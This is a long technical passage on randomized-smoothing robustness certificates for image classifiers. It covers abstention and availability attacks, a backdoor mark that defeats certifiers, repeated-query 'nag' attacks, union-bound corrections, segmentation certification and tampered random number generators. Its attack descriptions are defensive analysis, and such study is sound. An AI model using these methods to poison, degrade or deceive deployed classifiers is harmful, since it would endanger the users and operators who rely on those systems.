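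Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied a related threat to systems that certify each answer before using it. The attacker interferes with training, either directly or by slipping a few altered examples into the training data, so that a chosen visual mark makes certification fail. The system then can't use its main model on any input carrying the mark. This is an attack on availability, meaning the system's ability to do its job at all.

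In one test by Lorenz and colleagues on handwritten digits, altered examples made up 1 percent of the training data. The share of marked images with a certificate fell from 92.3 to 15.7 percent, while the share for unmarked images barely changed, so an ordinary evaluation would have missed the problem. Lorenz and colleagues tested only deterministic certifiers, which compute bounds through the network without sampling. They think it "likely" that similar attacks work on randomized smoothing, but did not test this.

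### What to do after an abstention

When the procedure declines only because the vote was close, the natural response is to draw more copies, though the procedure must be designed for the extra draws to keep its stated α. For an even chance of an answer at α = 0.001, PREDICT needs about 1,100 copies when the two leading classes are at 55 and 45 percent, about 27,000 at 51 and 49, and 2.7 million at 50.1 and 49.9. Drawing 2.7 million would take more than an hour at the ImageNet speed. Halving the lead quadruples the number of copies needed, so an attacker who can bring the classes close enough to a tie can push that number past any limit.

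**Use another model.** The alternative might be a simpler but more robust network, or a set of hand-written rules. Lorenz and colleagues describe the cost as a weighted average: if the system abstains on a share a of its inputs, its overall performance is

(1 − a) · (performance of the main model) + a · (performance of the fallback).

Suppose the main model is right 95 percent of the time when it answers, and a fallback that handles its abstentions is right 60 percent of the time. If the main model abstains on 4 percent of inputs, the whole system is right 93.6 percent of the time. An attacker who raises the abstention rate to 90 percent lowers that to 63.5 percent.

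An accurate but unprotected network is a riskier fallback than these averages suggest, because an attacker could use the same perturbation to force an abstention and fool the fallback. Horváth and colleagues' combined system, which certifies the choice between its two models, has a safer rule. When the votes on that choice are inconclusive, the system returns a label only if both models agree, and otherwise abstains.

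When the procedure abstains, the input can go to a person, who may well classify it correctly but is slow and expensive. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes seconds and an automated prediction takes milliseconds, a difference of about a thousand times. If 4 percent of inputs go to a person, the average time per input is about 40 times that of the model alone. An attacker who triggers abstentions in bulk can overwhelm the reviewers, for example at an app store that checks uncertain submissions by hand.

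When the procedure abstains, the system using it can decline to act. For example, a login system can refuse access when it can't identify the user, and a self-driving car can stop when its obstacle detection fails. This avoids acting on an unreliable label, but an attacker who can force abstentions can lock out a user or halt a car.

Lorenz and colleagues argue that wherever an attacker can trigger abstentions, the fallback has to be able to handle the system's full load, not just the 1 to 12 percent of photographs on which PREDICT abstained in the ImageNet test.

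## Will a deployed system return the certified answer?

A running system estimates g by taking a vote over perhaps 100 or 1,000 fresh noisy copies of the input, so the same file may get a different answer when someone submits it again. This can happen inside the certified radius even when the certificate is true, because the certificate guarantees that "heron" keeps the largest probability but not that it wins every vote.

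The literature often blurs the difference between the smoothed classifier g and the majority vote that approximates it. Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, call g the "ideal" smoothed classifier, then use the same letter for the vote. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, distinguish the two. They object to the idea that a certified system no longer needs testing against attacks, because the certificate describes a classifier "which does not exist in practice." The majority vote used in practice gives random answers near g's decision boundary.

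### The vote near the edge of the ball

In the running example (σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99), the certified radius computed from exact probabilities is 1.163. At distance 1.1, the probability of "heron" may be as low as 0.55. Suppose it is 0.55 and "crane" has the other 0.45. The table compares a plain majority vote with PREDICT at α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Majority favors "heron" | PREDICT returns "heron" | PREDICT abstains |
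|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 1% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 44% | 56% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

With 100 copies, a plain majority vote returns "crane" in 13 percent of runs and ties in 5 percent, so it fails to favor "heron" 18 percent of the time. PREDICT returns a label only when the lead is statistically significant. It returns "crane" in about 7 runs per million, but it almost always abstains.

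With 1,000 copies, the majority is nearly always right, yet PREDICT still abstains more than half the time because it has no access to the true probabilities. A count of 540 votes for "heron" is typical of this input, but an evenly split input would also give "heron" 540 or more votes about 6 times in 1,000 runs.

Drawing more noisy copies helps at any fixed distance, but no fixed number is enough for every distance up to the certified radius. At distance 1.16, the lowest possible probability of "heron" is about 0.5025, and at that probability a plain majority of 10,000 votes would pick "crane" 30 percent of the time.

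These are worst cases, and on unperturbed photographs PREDICT rarely returns a different class from g. Cohen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, taking the most common answer among 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph as g's answer. The share of photographs on which PREDICT returned a different class rounded to zero, even when it used only 100 copies.

### Adding the two failure probabilities

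Suppose a developer runs CERTIFY on a photograph x with failure probability α_C and gets the class ĉ and radius R. Later an attacker submits x + δ, with ‖δ‖ below R, and the system answers using PREDICT with failure probability α_P. If PREDICT returns a class other than ĉ, then at least one of two things has happened:

- The certificate is false.
- PREDICT has returned a class other than g(x + δ).

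If neither had happened, g(x + δ) would be ĉ and PREDICT would have returned ĉ or abstained. The first event has probability at most α_C and the second at most α_P, so

P(PREDICT returns a class other than ĉ) ≤ α_C + α_P.

With both set to 0.001, the limit is 0.2 percent. The probability is over the noise in both runs.

The attacker may know the noise that CERTIFY used, but not the noise that PREDICT will use, because PREDICT's guarantee applies to an input chosen independently of its noise. Someone who knew all 100 noise patterns in advance could search for a perturbation that changes f's answer on most of the noisy copies, and one might exist even where "heron" has a large lead under fresh noise.

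Zargarbashi and colleagues include this condition in their threat model. Their attacker knows the network and the clean input, but the system draws new noise for every query, after the attacker has chosen the perturbation. They point out that this doesn't require keeping a seed secret forever.

The bound limits wrong answers but not abstentions, and it assumes that someone has certified x. Lorenz and colleagues distinguish offline certification, which a developer performs on a test set before deployment, from online certification, which the system performs on each input it receives. Offline certification does not provide a certificate for a new user's photograph. The test results estimate how often such photographs would be robust, and the estimate is reliable only to the extent that the new photographs resemble the test set.

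With online certification, the system answers with the class that CERTIFY returns for the received image. There is no second vote and so no α_P, but every answer takes as much computation as a certificate.

### Attackers who try again

An attacker may be able to submit many images and need only one wrong answer. If all k submissions lie within R of the certified photograph, the chance that PREDICT returns a class other than ĉ at least once is at most

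α_C + kα_P.

The first term doesn't grow with k because the certificate is either true for the whole ball or false. The second term grows with k because each run of PREDICT uses fresh noise and has its own chance of error. The bound holds even if the attacker uses each answer to choose the next perturbation.

With both failure probabilities at 0.001, the bound is about 1.1 percent for 10 queries and useless for 1,000. A developer who expects up to k queries can run PREDICT with α_P divided by k. For k = 1,000, this raises the share of votes PREDICT requires from 55.3 to 57.8 percent when there are 1,000 votes, or from 51.7 to 52.5 percent when there are 10,000.

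An attacker gets closer to this bound the more nearly the perturbation ties the vote. If two classes are almost tied, PREDICT with 100 copies returns the wrong one about once in 2,300 runs, which take about six minutes at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported. At distance 1.1 in the running example, the attacker would need about 135,000 tries on average, or nearly six hours.

Client software can cause the same problem without an attacker if it resubmits an image after every abstention until it gets a label. If "heron" has probability 0.501 and "crane" 0.499, the label it receives is wrong 46 percent of the time. PREDICT's guarantee applies to one run, so a system that retries automatically has to count every attempt when bounding its chance of error.

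A plain majority vote is much easier to defeat by resubmitting the same image until the label changes. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this weakness the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If each answer is correct with probability p, N independent answers are all correct with probability pᴺ. At distance 1.1 with 100 copies per vote, ten submissions would produce at least one majority for "crane" 76 percent of the time.

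Lucas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They ran the base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. They compared this with a version that reused the same noise for every prediction. As the number of attempts grew, the version with fresh noise became less likely than the fixed-noise version to get every answer right, even with 100 copies per vote.

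The test used unperturbed images, so it shows that some ordinary images are close enough to a tie that repeating the vote can change the answer. It is weaker evidence about PREDICT, because each vote returned the most common class and never abstained. On those images, PREDICT would mostly have abstained instead of returning a wrong label.

Reusing the same noise stops repeated submissions from changing the answer, but it makes any error permanent. The certificate also no longer holds if the attacker knows the reused noise, as Lucas and colleagues acknowledge.

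Designers of other defenses face the same choice. *ADS-C* (2026) describes a defense against people who copy a model by collecting its answers. It distorts the answers in a fixed way for each input, because an attacker could average out distortions that changed with every query. As a result, the same inputs always get wrong labels, which the paper considers arguably better than inconsistent answers. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) rejects a randomized version of its own method because an attacker could repeat one query until both possible outputs appeared, then use the difference.

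A smoothed classifier can partly avoid this problem by storing its first answer to each image and returning that answer if the identical image is submitted again. The first answer still uses fresh noise, so PREDICT's guarantee holds for each new image. An attacker can bypass the stored answers by changing one pixel very slightly, but each altered image counts as a new query in the bound above. The system therefore also needs a query limit, ideally one that several accounts working together can't evade.

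### What counts as a successful attack?

If the system's answers are random, an image may fool it on some runs and not on others. Maho and colleagues therefore assign each adversarial example a success rate, the probability that the finite vote returns a class other than the one g gives the original image.

An attacker who needs to succeed reliably has to move the input past g's boundary. For a flat boundary with σ = 0.5 and 100 copies per vote, an 80 percent success rate requires moving it about 0.06 past the boundary. An attacker who can retry can stop short of the boundary. At 0.07 inside it, a plain majority picks the wrong class about 10 percent of the time, so ten tries succeed with probability 65 percent.

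Maho and colleagues also attacked smoothed ImageNet classifiers with three methods that use only the returned label, with up to 2,000 queries for each of 200 photographs. The perturbations they found were at least 30 times as large as the certified radii. Surprisingly, the classifiers resisted these attacks better when they used fewer noisy copies per vote.

This is weak evidence that small votes are safer. All three attacks find the boundary by repeatedly halving an interval, and a random answer can make the search keep the wrong half. One of the attacks sometimes crashed. An attacker who expected random answers could repeat each query and take the most common result, though this would require more queries.

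Lucas and colleagues found that when the attacker knew the network, smoothing with fresh noise was about as robust as smoothing with fixed noise once each vote used around five noisy copies. The protection seems to come from combining many noisy copies rather than from the noise being unpredictable.

Their broader claim, that defenses lose no robustness when designers remove the randomness, is harder to accept. They also tested DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model before classification. Its accuracy under attack was 88 percent with fresh noise, 83 percent when it alternated between two noise patterns, and 67 percent with one fixed pattern. The attack may have been less effective against the random version, but their experiment can't rule out a real loss of robustness.

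### A radius with a margin

The minimum lead that Cohen and colleagues suggested certifying as a remedy for forced abstentions also solves most of the problem of repeated queries.

The top class keeps a probability of at least q within the radius

R_q = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

With q = 0.6, the running example's radius shrinks from 1.163 to about 1.04. Within that distance, "heron" gets at least 600 of 1,000 votes on average, and PREDICT requires 553 if all the other votes go to one rival. PREDICT therefore returns "heron" about 99.9 percent of the time. If the other votes are split among several classes, "heron" needs fewer votes.

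For the running example with exact probabilities, the table gives the largest radius within which PREDICT is guaranteed to answer at least 99.9 percent of the time. The times are for an ImageNet photograph at the 2019 speed.

| Noisy copies per answer | Required top-class probability | Radius | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.15 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 1.04 | 1.5 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.53 | 1.12 | 15 seconds |

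The step from 100 to 1,000 copies recovers most of the lost radius, and the next step adds less than a tenth.

In practice, CERTIFY's lower bound p_low replaces p_A. With 99,000 of 100,000 votes for "heron," the radius for q = 0.6 is 1.02. The margin doesn't increase the failure probability, because if p_low is at or below the true probability, the formula is valid for every q at once. A developer can therefore choose the margin after running CERTIFY.

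The combined guarantee now covers abstentions too. Let β be the chance that a class with probability q gets too few votes to pass PREDICT's test. For any one perturbation shorter than R_q, chosen without knowledge of PREDICT's noise,

P(PREDICT does not return ĉ) ≤ α_C + β.

With α_C = 0.001, q = 0.6 and 1,000 copies, β is about 0.001 and the total is about 0.2 percent.

Repeated queries become much less risky. If "heron" has probability 0.6, PREDICT with 1,000 copies returns another class less than once in 10²¹ runs. A plain majority vote over the same number of copies fails to favor "heron" about once in 10 billion runs, so the chance of at least one failure in a million queries is roughly 1 in 10,000. The α_C term remains because changing the voting procedure can't correct a false certificate.

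Requiring a margin makes the certified radius smaller. At σ = 0.5, an input needs an ordinary radius of about 1.13 to have a radius of 1.0 with q = 0.6. If papers required this margin, certified accuracy at 1.0 would fall, but it would be closer to what users experience.

With many classes, one can certify the lead directly. At distance ‖δ‖, the top class leads every other class by at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ).

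For two classes, q = 0.6 corresponds to a lead of 0.2. Kumar and colleagues derived a similar certificate for systems that average the network's confidence scores. It gives a radius within which the average score, or the gap between two classes' averages, stays above a chosen threshold. The certificate applies to the exact average over all noise, so a system that averages only 100 scores must still allow for sampling error.

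### Recording and checking decisions

If a user disputes an answer and an auditor reruns the system on the same file, a different result doesn't prove that anything went wrong. At distance 1.1 with 1,000 copies, two runs of PREDICT give different results about half the time, with one returning "heron" and the other abstaining.

An auditor may want to know whether the system followed its procedure. That requires a replay with the same noise, so the system has to log:

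- the exact image that f's noise was added to, after any resizing or cropping;
- the versions of the network and the code;
- σ, the number of copies and α;
- the random number generator and its seed;
- the votes for each class and the final result, including every abstention and retry.

Storing the noise for 100 copies of a 224-by-224 color image would take about 60 megabytes, but a seed takes only a few bytes. The logged seeds must not allow anyone to predict future noise.

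A system that chooses the noise level σ separately for each image has to log that choice too. Hase and colleagues choose σ by running a second network on several noisy copies of the image and taking the median output, so σ can vary between runs on the same image. Their certificate allows for this by taking the smallest radius over all the values of σ that the median might plausibly have produced. If any of those values gives a wrong label or an abstention, the radius is zero.

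Replaying the system with the same noise can't show whether its answer matched that of the smoothed classifier g, because the replay repeats any unlucky draw exactly. To check the match, the auditor needs fresh noise and usually a larger sample. If the true class probabilities are 55 and 45 percent, a majority vote over 10,000 new noisy copies of the input will almost always return the more likely class. The auditor should fix the sample size and the number of reruns in advance, since someone who can keep rerunning the system could eventually get the label they prefer.

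Khilji and colleagues' study of the CIFAR-10 classifier that discarded low-confidence copies is a good model for such an audit. They identified the exact revision of the published code, traced the lines that turned vote counts into a radius, and reran the released network with a recorded seed and the published sample sizes. They also recorded details that could change a count, such as which class wins when two scores tie. Repeating the run exactly, however many times, would not have revealed the faulty radius, because the error was in the code's formula.

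Publishing the vote counts would help outside auditors, but it would also show attackers which images are close to a tie. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) recommends showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Secrecy offers limited protection. Anyone who has f and knows σ can run CERTIFY themselves. Someone who can only submit images can still learn from repeated answers. For example, if a system that uses 1,000 noisy copies abstains on 56 percent of tries, the two leading classes probably have probabilities near 55 and 45 percent. Keeping the counts in a private log slows this search, and limiting queries slows it further.

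## What does the failure probability mean over many inputs?

The failure probability α applies to one run of CERTIFY. A developer who certifies a whole test set, or every image a service receives, takes that risk again with each image.

Suppose a service runs CERTIFY on a million images with α = 0.001. The expected number of false certificates is at most 1,000. This holds for any set of images, because α limits the risk for each input and not just the average over inputs. The chance of at least one false certificate in N runs is at most Nα, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). For 500 images the limit is 50 percent, or 39 percent if every run uses independent noise. For a million images Nα is greater than 1, so the bound gives no information.

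A smaller α fixes this, and when the sample is large, it reduces the certified radius only slightly. To keep the chance of any false certificate among a million below 0.1 percent, the service can set α to 10⁻⁹ for each run. With 100,000 copies, that shrinks the radius in the running example by only about 1.5 percent.

N has to count every run, including those that abstain, because each had a chance to fail. *RubricWorld* (2026), which certifies changes to the instructions of language models that grade answers, applies the same rule over time. A joint claim about several rounds has to divide the failure probability among the statements made in all of them. If the number of images a service will receive is unknown, it can allow the kth image a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)), the schedule that Voráček uses within a single test. These probabilities add up to at most α however long the service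 runs. With α = 0.001, the millionth image is allowed about 10⁻¹⁵, and its largest possible radius is still 3.39σ, compared with 3.81σ for an image allowed the full 0.001.

### False certificates among those issued

α limits false certificates as a share of all runs, and many runs may produce no certificate. The share of false certificates among those a developer holds can therefore exceed 0.1 percent.

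Suppose a developer tests 1,000 inputs at a stated radius with α = 0.001. The smoothed classifier g is robust at that radius on only ten of them, and CERTIFY certifies all ten. For each of the other 990, the probability of a false certificate is up to 0.001, so the expected number of false certificates is up to 0.99. About one certificate in eleven could be false. If g were robust on none of the inputs, any certificate it received would be false, however small α was.

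Results would come near this worst case only if almost all of the 990 inputs lay just short of the threshold. At σ = 0.5, CERTIFY returns a radius of 0.5 or more only if p_low reaches Φ(1), or about 0.8413. If the top class's true probability is exactly 0.8413, p_low reaches that threshold in about 0.1 percent of runs with 100,000 copies. If the true probability is 0.84, p_low reaches it about once in 90,000 runs, and if it is 0.83, less than once in 10³⁰. Voráček makes the same observation about the opposite mistake, rejecting an input that should pass. With a true probability of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4, even 1,000 copies reduce the chance of that mistake to about 2 in a billion.

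The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues allow a rough estimate for real photographs. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy fell from 46 percent at radius 0.5 to 37 percent at radius 1.0, so about 9 percent of the images had a top-class probability between 0.841 and 0.977. If probabilities just below 0.841 are about as common as those in this range, a million photographs would yield less than one correctly labeled image with a false certificate at radius 0.5, compared with a limit of about 540 from α alone.

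This estimate is for one fixed radius. If the radius is instead whatever CERTIFY returns for each image, p_low is too high in nearly 0.1 percent of runs on most images, but usually by a tiny amount.

### Certified accuracy and its correction

Nobody can compute g's certified accuracy exactly for a neural network, so papers report approximate certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which CERTIFY returns the right class and a radius of at least r. This figure is usually too low, because CERTIFY abstains on some inputs and understates the radius on others, but a few false certificates could make it too high.

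Cohen and colleagues show how to turn the approximate figure into a guaranteed lower limit on the true one. Let m be the number of test inputs, and let Y be the number that CERTIFY labels correctly and certifies at radius r. Let m_good be the number of inputs on which g really is correct and robust at r, and let m_bad be the number of remaining inputs. The true figure is m_good/m.

The count Y includes some number Y_bad of inputs that don't deserve it. Each of the m_bad inputs enters the count with probability at most α, so Y_bad has a mean of at most αm_bad and, if every run uses independent noise, a variance of at most α(1 − α)m_bad. Bernstein's inequality limits how far a sum of independent quantities between 0 and 1 is likely to exceed its mean, given its variance. With probability at least 1 − ρ,

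Y_bad ≤ αm_bad + √(2m_bad α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)) + ln(1/ρ)/3.

Here ρ is the failure probability allowed for the summary figure, separate from the α of each certificate. The other Y − Y_bad inputs are all good ones, so m_good is at least Y − Y_bad. Now replace m_bad with m − m_good in the first term and with the larger number m under the square root. Collecting the m_good terms and dividing by m(1 − α) gives

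m_good/m ≥ [ Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m) ] / (1 − α).

For 500 images, with α = ρ = 0.001 and a reported certified accuracy of 49 percent (245 images), the three terms subtracted are 0.0010, 0.0053 and 0.0046, which leaves 0.4791. With 99.9 percent confidence, the true certified accuracy on these images is therefore at least 47.9 percent. Cohen and colleagues plotted the corrected and uncorrected figures for ImageNet and reported the uncorrected ones because the two curves almost overlapped.

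Bernstein's inequality is loose for events this rare. An exact binomial calculation with the same inputs guarantees 242 images, or 48.4 percent. The correction also shrinks as the test set grows. With 50,000 images, the formula lowers 49 percent to 48.9 percent.

The correction matters more at large radii, where few images have certificates. If CERTIFY certifies only five of the 500 images, the formula gives no guarantee. The guarantee also holds for only one radius at a time. Replacing ρ with ρ/10 makes it hold for ten radii on the same curve together, and lowers the 48 percent figure by about a quarter of a percentage point.

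**The choice of test images.** The corrected figure describes the 500 images that Cohen and colleagues tested, which were every hundredth image in ImageNet's validation set. Most readers want to know how the classifier would do on other photographs of the same kind. A different 500 would give a different result, with a standard error of

√(0.49 × 0.51/500) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. This randomness comes from the data, not from the noise, and the correction doesn't cover it. Neither a smaller α nor more noisy copies would reduce it.

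If the images are a random sample, one lower limit can account for error from both the noise draws and the choice of images. Let A be the certified accuracy over the whole population. A randomly chosen image is counted as certified with probability at most A + α(1 − A). The 99.9 percent Clopper–Pearson lower bound for 245 successes in 500 is about 0.421, and solving for A gives a lower limit of about 42 percent. Accounting for the noise draws alone lowers the observed 49 percent by one point, and accounting for the choice of images lowers it by about six more. On a test set of this size, a difference of one or two points between two papers is weak evidence that one method is better.

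### Rerunning and choosing the best result

An abstention never counts as a failure, but each time CERTIFY is rerun after one, there is a new chance of a false certificate. With k independent runs, the chance of at least one false certificate can be as high as 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ, which is close to kα when kα is small. Ten runs at α = 0.001 can raise it to about 1 percent. If an image is evenly split between two classes, a developer who reruns CERTIFY at this α until it returns a certificate will need about 1,000 runs on average, or 30 hours at the 2019 ImageNet speed, and the certificate will be false. Running CERTIFY k times and keeping the largest radius raises the failure probability in the same way.

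Voráček notes that a first test at level α uses up the entire allowed failure probability, leaving none for a second. The developer can instead fix the number of runs, k, in advance and allow each a failure probability of α/k, as Horváth and colleagues' adaptive method does. With 100,000 copies per run, allowing for ten runs reduces the radius in the running example by only about 0.003.

Another honest approach is to experiment freely, then run once more with fresh noise at the full α and report the result, even if it is an abstention. CERTIFY already treats its pilot sample this way. Either approach requires a record of the runs, because a reader who sees only the successful certificate can't tell how many attempts came before it.

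**Several noise levels.** A developer might run CERTIFY at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 and keep the largest radius for each image. Using α/3 for each run accounts for the sampling error. But each noise level defines a different smoothed classifier g, and a certificate for one doesn't apply to the others. If the system picks σ after looking at the image, a small perturbation might change which σ it picks and therefore the label. No value of α prevents this, so the system has to either certify the choice of σ as well, as Hase and colleagues do, or use one σ for every input.

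Cohen and colleagues keep σ fixed for each classifier, but their headline results give the best σ for each radius. No single classifier in the paper achieves both the 49 percent at radius 0.5 and the 37 percent at radius 1.0. (The summary table credits the 19 percent at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.50, which can't certify beyond 1.906. The detailed results show that it belongs to σ = 1.00, whose accuracy on unperturbed images is 44 percent, not 57.)

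Choosing σ on the test images also favors whichever classifier happens to do better on those images. At radius 0.5, σ = 0.25 beat σ = 0.50 by 49 to 46 percent, a gap small enough that the order might reverse on another 500 images. Choosing σ on separate images avoids this problem.

### Certifying every pixel of an image

In the examples so far, the union bound has barely weakened the certificates. It weakens them much more in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image, for instance as road, car or pedestrian. A street scene from the Cityscapes dataset has 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, so a certificate for one image involves about 2.1 million decisions.

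*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) first considers two direct approaches. One treats the labeling of the whole image as a single class. This fails because changing any one pixel's label produces a different class, so no class gets a majority. With only 100 pixels, each keeping its most common label on 99 percent of noisy copies independently of the others, the most common labeling would appear on 37 percent of the copies.

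The other approach runs CERTIFY on each pixel and takes the smallest radius. One unstable pixel, perhaps on the edge of a car, can then make the method abstain on the whole image. Errors also accumulate, so at α = 0.001 per pixel, up to about 2,100 pixels per image could have false certificates.

SegCertify fixes a threshold τ in advance, such as 0.75. The smoothed model leaves a pixel blank if its top class has probability τ or less. By the radius theorem, every other pixel keeps its label within the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

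1. Draw a few noisy copies of the image (10 for Cityscapes) and guess each pixel's top class.
2. Draw n new copies and count the votes for each guess. All pixels share the same copies.
3. For each pixel, compute a p-value, the probability of at least that many votes if the true probability were only τ.
4. Apply a correction for multiple tests, and leave blank every pixel that doesn't pass.

With probability at least 1 − α, the certificates for all pixels that receive a label are simultaneously correct. Here again, a certificate is correct if the smoothed model keeps the label, even if the label itself is wrong.

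The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which requires each of the N p-values to be at most α/N. It follows from the union bound, so it is valid even though pixels sharing the same noise tend to fail together. For n = 100 and τ = 0.75, a pixel needs 89 votes when tested alone at α = 0.001, and 98 when it is one of 2.1 million. A pixel whose true probability is 0.95 gets at least 89 votes 99.6 percent of the time, but at least 98 only 12 percent of the time.

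Fischer and colleagues prefer Holm's correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with α/N, the second with α/(N − 1) and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. The chance that any pixel passes wrongly is still at most α. Suppose N₀ of the pixels should not pass. When the first of them is tested, at least N₀ pixels remain, including that one, so its threshold is at most α/N₀. By the union bound, the chance that any of the N₀ has a p-value that small is at most α.

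Holm's correction is never worse than Bonferroni's, but here it helps only slightly. In the Cityscapes example, the requirement drops from 98 votes to 97 once about 77 percent of the pixels have passed. In most of Fischer and colleagues' tests, the share of blank pixels differed by at most about 0.3 percentage points between the two corrections, and the largest difference was 1.7 points.

The results below are averages over 100 images from each dataset, with α = 0.001 per image. Pascal Context has smaller images than Cityscapes and more classes (59 compared with 19). "Scale" is the size at which the network processes the image, relative to the original.

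| Dataset and scale | σ | Copies counted | Certified radius | Pixels labeled correctly | Pixels left blank | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, 0.5 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.17 | 88% | 6% | 76 |
| Cityscapes, 0.25 | 0.25 | 500 | 0.41 | 83% | 11% | 229 |
| Cityscapes, 0.25 | 0.50 | 500 | 0.82 | 77% | 20% | 230 |
| Pascal Context, 1.0 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.17 | 55% | 22% | 19 |
| Pascal Context, 0.25 | 0.50 | 500 | 0.82 | 10% | 61% | 33 |

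At full scale, an ordinary network correctly labels 97 percent of Cityscapes pixels and 77 percent of Pascal Context pixels, taking about half a second or less per image. The accuracy loss on Pascal Context comes mainly from the base classifier, which was right on only 53 percent of pixels after training on noisy images, even before smoothing.

A pixel may be blank correctly, because its true probability is below τ, or unnecessarily, because the sample was too small to show that the probability is above τ. In a simulation with 100 pixels, wrong guesses from the pilot sample caused most of the unnecessary blanks. Raising both samples from 100 to 1,000 copies nearly eliminated them.

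The correction also limits the radius. Even a pixel with unanimous votes passes only if τⁿ is at most α/N. With 300 copies and 2.1 million pixels, τ can't exceed about 0.931. Fischer and colleagues saw this limit in practice. With 300 copies, accuracy declined slowly up to τ = 0.92 and then collapsed. For a single pixel, the limit would have been 0.977, so at σ = 0.25 the correction cuts the largest possible radius from 0.50 to 0.37. Using 100,000 copies would make the loss in radius small, but at full scale that would take roughly 16 hours per image.

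**Tolerating a few errors.** A single false pixel in two million may not matter. SegCertify can instead limit the chance of more than b false pixels, for a number b chosen in advance. In a simulation with a million pixels, tolerating one error greatly reduced the number of blanks. One could go further and control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false certificates among those issued. α did not control this rate in the example with ten robust inputs. Fischer and colleagues don't pursue this approach because they consider it too weak to count as certified robustness.

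SegCertify also ignores the difficulty of changing every pixel's label with a single perturbation. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger et al., 2022) takes advantage of this difficulty by smoothing each region of the image with its own noise, which is weak near the region and strong far from it. An attacker then has to divide a limited perturbation among regions, and the certificate gives a minimum number of pixels that keep their labels.

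This certificate needs a separate lower bound for each pixel's probability. Schuchardt and colleagues divide α equally among the N pixels, which is valid, but they also recommend an invalid version of Holm's correction. It gives the pixel with the most votes a Clopper–Pearson bound at level α/N, the next one α/(N − 1), and the last one the full α. Holm's proof requires thresholds fixed in advance, but here they depend on the votes. With two pixels whose probabilities are far apart, the order is practically certain, so the bounds fail with probabilities of about α/2 and α, for a total of 1.5α. With 1,000 such pixels, the total would be about 7.5α.

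## What must be true of the random numbers and the arithmetic?

The proofs behind CERTIFY assume perfectly random Gaussian noise and exact real numbers, but a computer usually produces its noise with a deterministic formula, and it rounds most results. The guarantee therefore depends on five assumptions, each of which can fail without causing an error message.

| Assumption | What happens if it fails | Layer affected |
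|---|---|---|
| The noise draws are independent | The vote count no longer follows the binomial distribution | Sampling |
| The noise is Gaussian | The votes describe a different smoothed classifier, and the radius formula doesn't apply to it | Smoothing |
| Its standard deviation is the stated σ | The formula multiplies by the wrong number | Smoothing |
| Whoever chose the input didn't know the draws | The sample may be unrepresentative by design | Sampling |
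| The arithmetic is exact | Noisy copies of two nearby images may have almost nothing in common | Smoothing |

A smaller α fixes none of these failures, because α only allows for bad luck in a fair sample. Suppose a faulty generator repeats itself, so the 100,000 noisy copies in the running example are 1,000 distinct copies used 100 times each. CERTIFY would treat 990 "heron" votes out of 1,000 as 99,000 out of 100,000. Its lower limit would exceed the true probability of 0.99 in about 46 percent of runs instead of 0.1 percent. Lowering α to 10⁻⁹ would still leave a failure rate of about 33 percent.

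An ordinary programming mistake can make σ wrong. Many programs rescale pixel values before passing them to a network, for example by dividing them by 0.25. If the code adds noise of 0.5 after this step instead of before, the noise is only 0.125 on the original scale. Every reported radius is then four times as large as it should be.

*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) also requires that the base classifier's answers not depend on earlier inputs or outputs. A classifier that returned one class for its first million calls and another afterwards could pass certification and then change its answer for every input.

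### Altered random numbers

A pseudorandom generator is a formula that expands a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The numbers in this sequence are spread evenly over a range, and software then converts them into draws from a bell curve.

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, studied what an attacker could do by tampering with this process. There is a precedent in cryptography, where the US National Security Agency promoted a random number generator that had a hidden weakness and became a default in commercial software. Dahiya and colleagues certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25, 10,000 noisy copies of each image and α = 0.001, first with normal noise and then with altered noise.

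They first replaced the Gaussian distribution entirely. Uniform noise inflated many radii, but the classifier kept the right label for only 128 of the 374 images it had originally labeled correctly. They then made smaller changes to the standard generator in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, which made the resulting bell curve lopsided, too concentrated near zero, or too flat. The table compares the radii from altered and unaltered noise for images that got the same label with both. The frequency test checks whether zeros and ones are equally common in a stream of a million bits, and a good generator should pass at least 980 times in 1,000.

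| Shape of the altered noise | Images with radius inflated more than 1.5 times | Largest inflation | Frequency tests passed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided, strongest setting | 28% | 81 times | 0 |
| Lopsided, mildest setting | 9% | 18 times | 299 |
| Concentrated, strongest setting | 26% | 41 times | 0 |
| Concentrated, mildest setting | 7% | 6 times | 309 |
| Flattened, strongest setting | 4% | 2 times | 0 |

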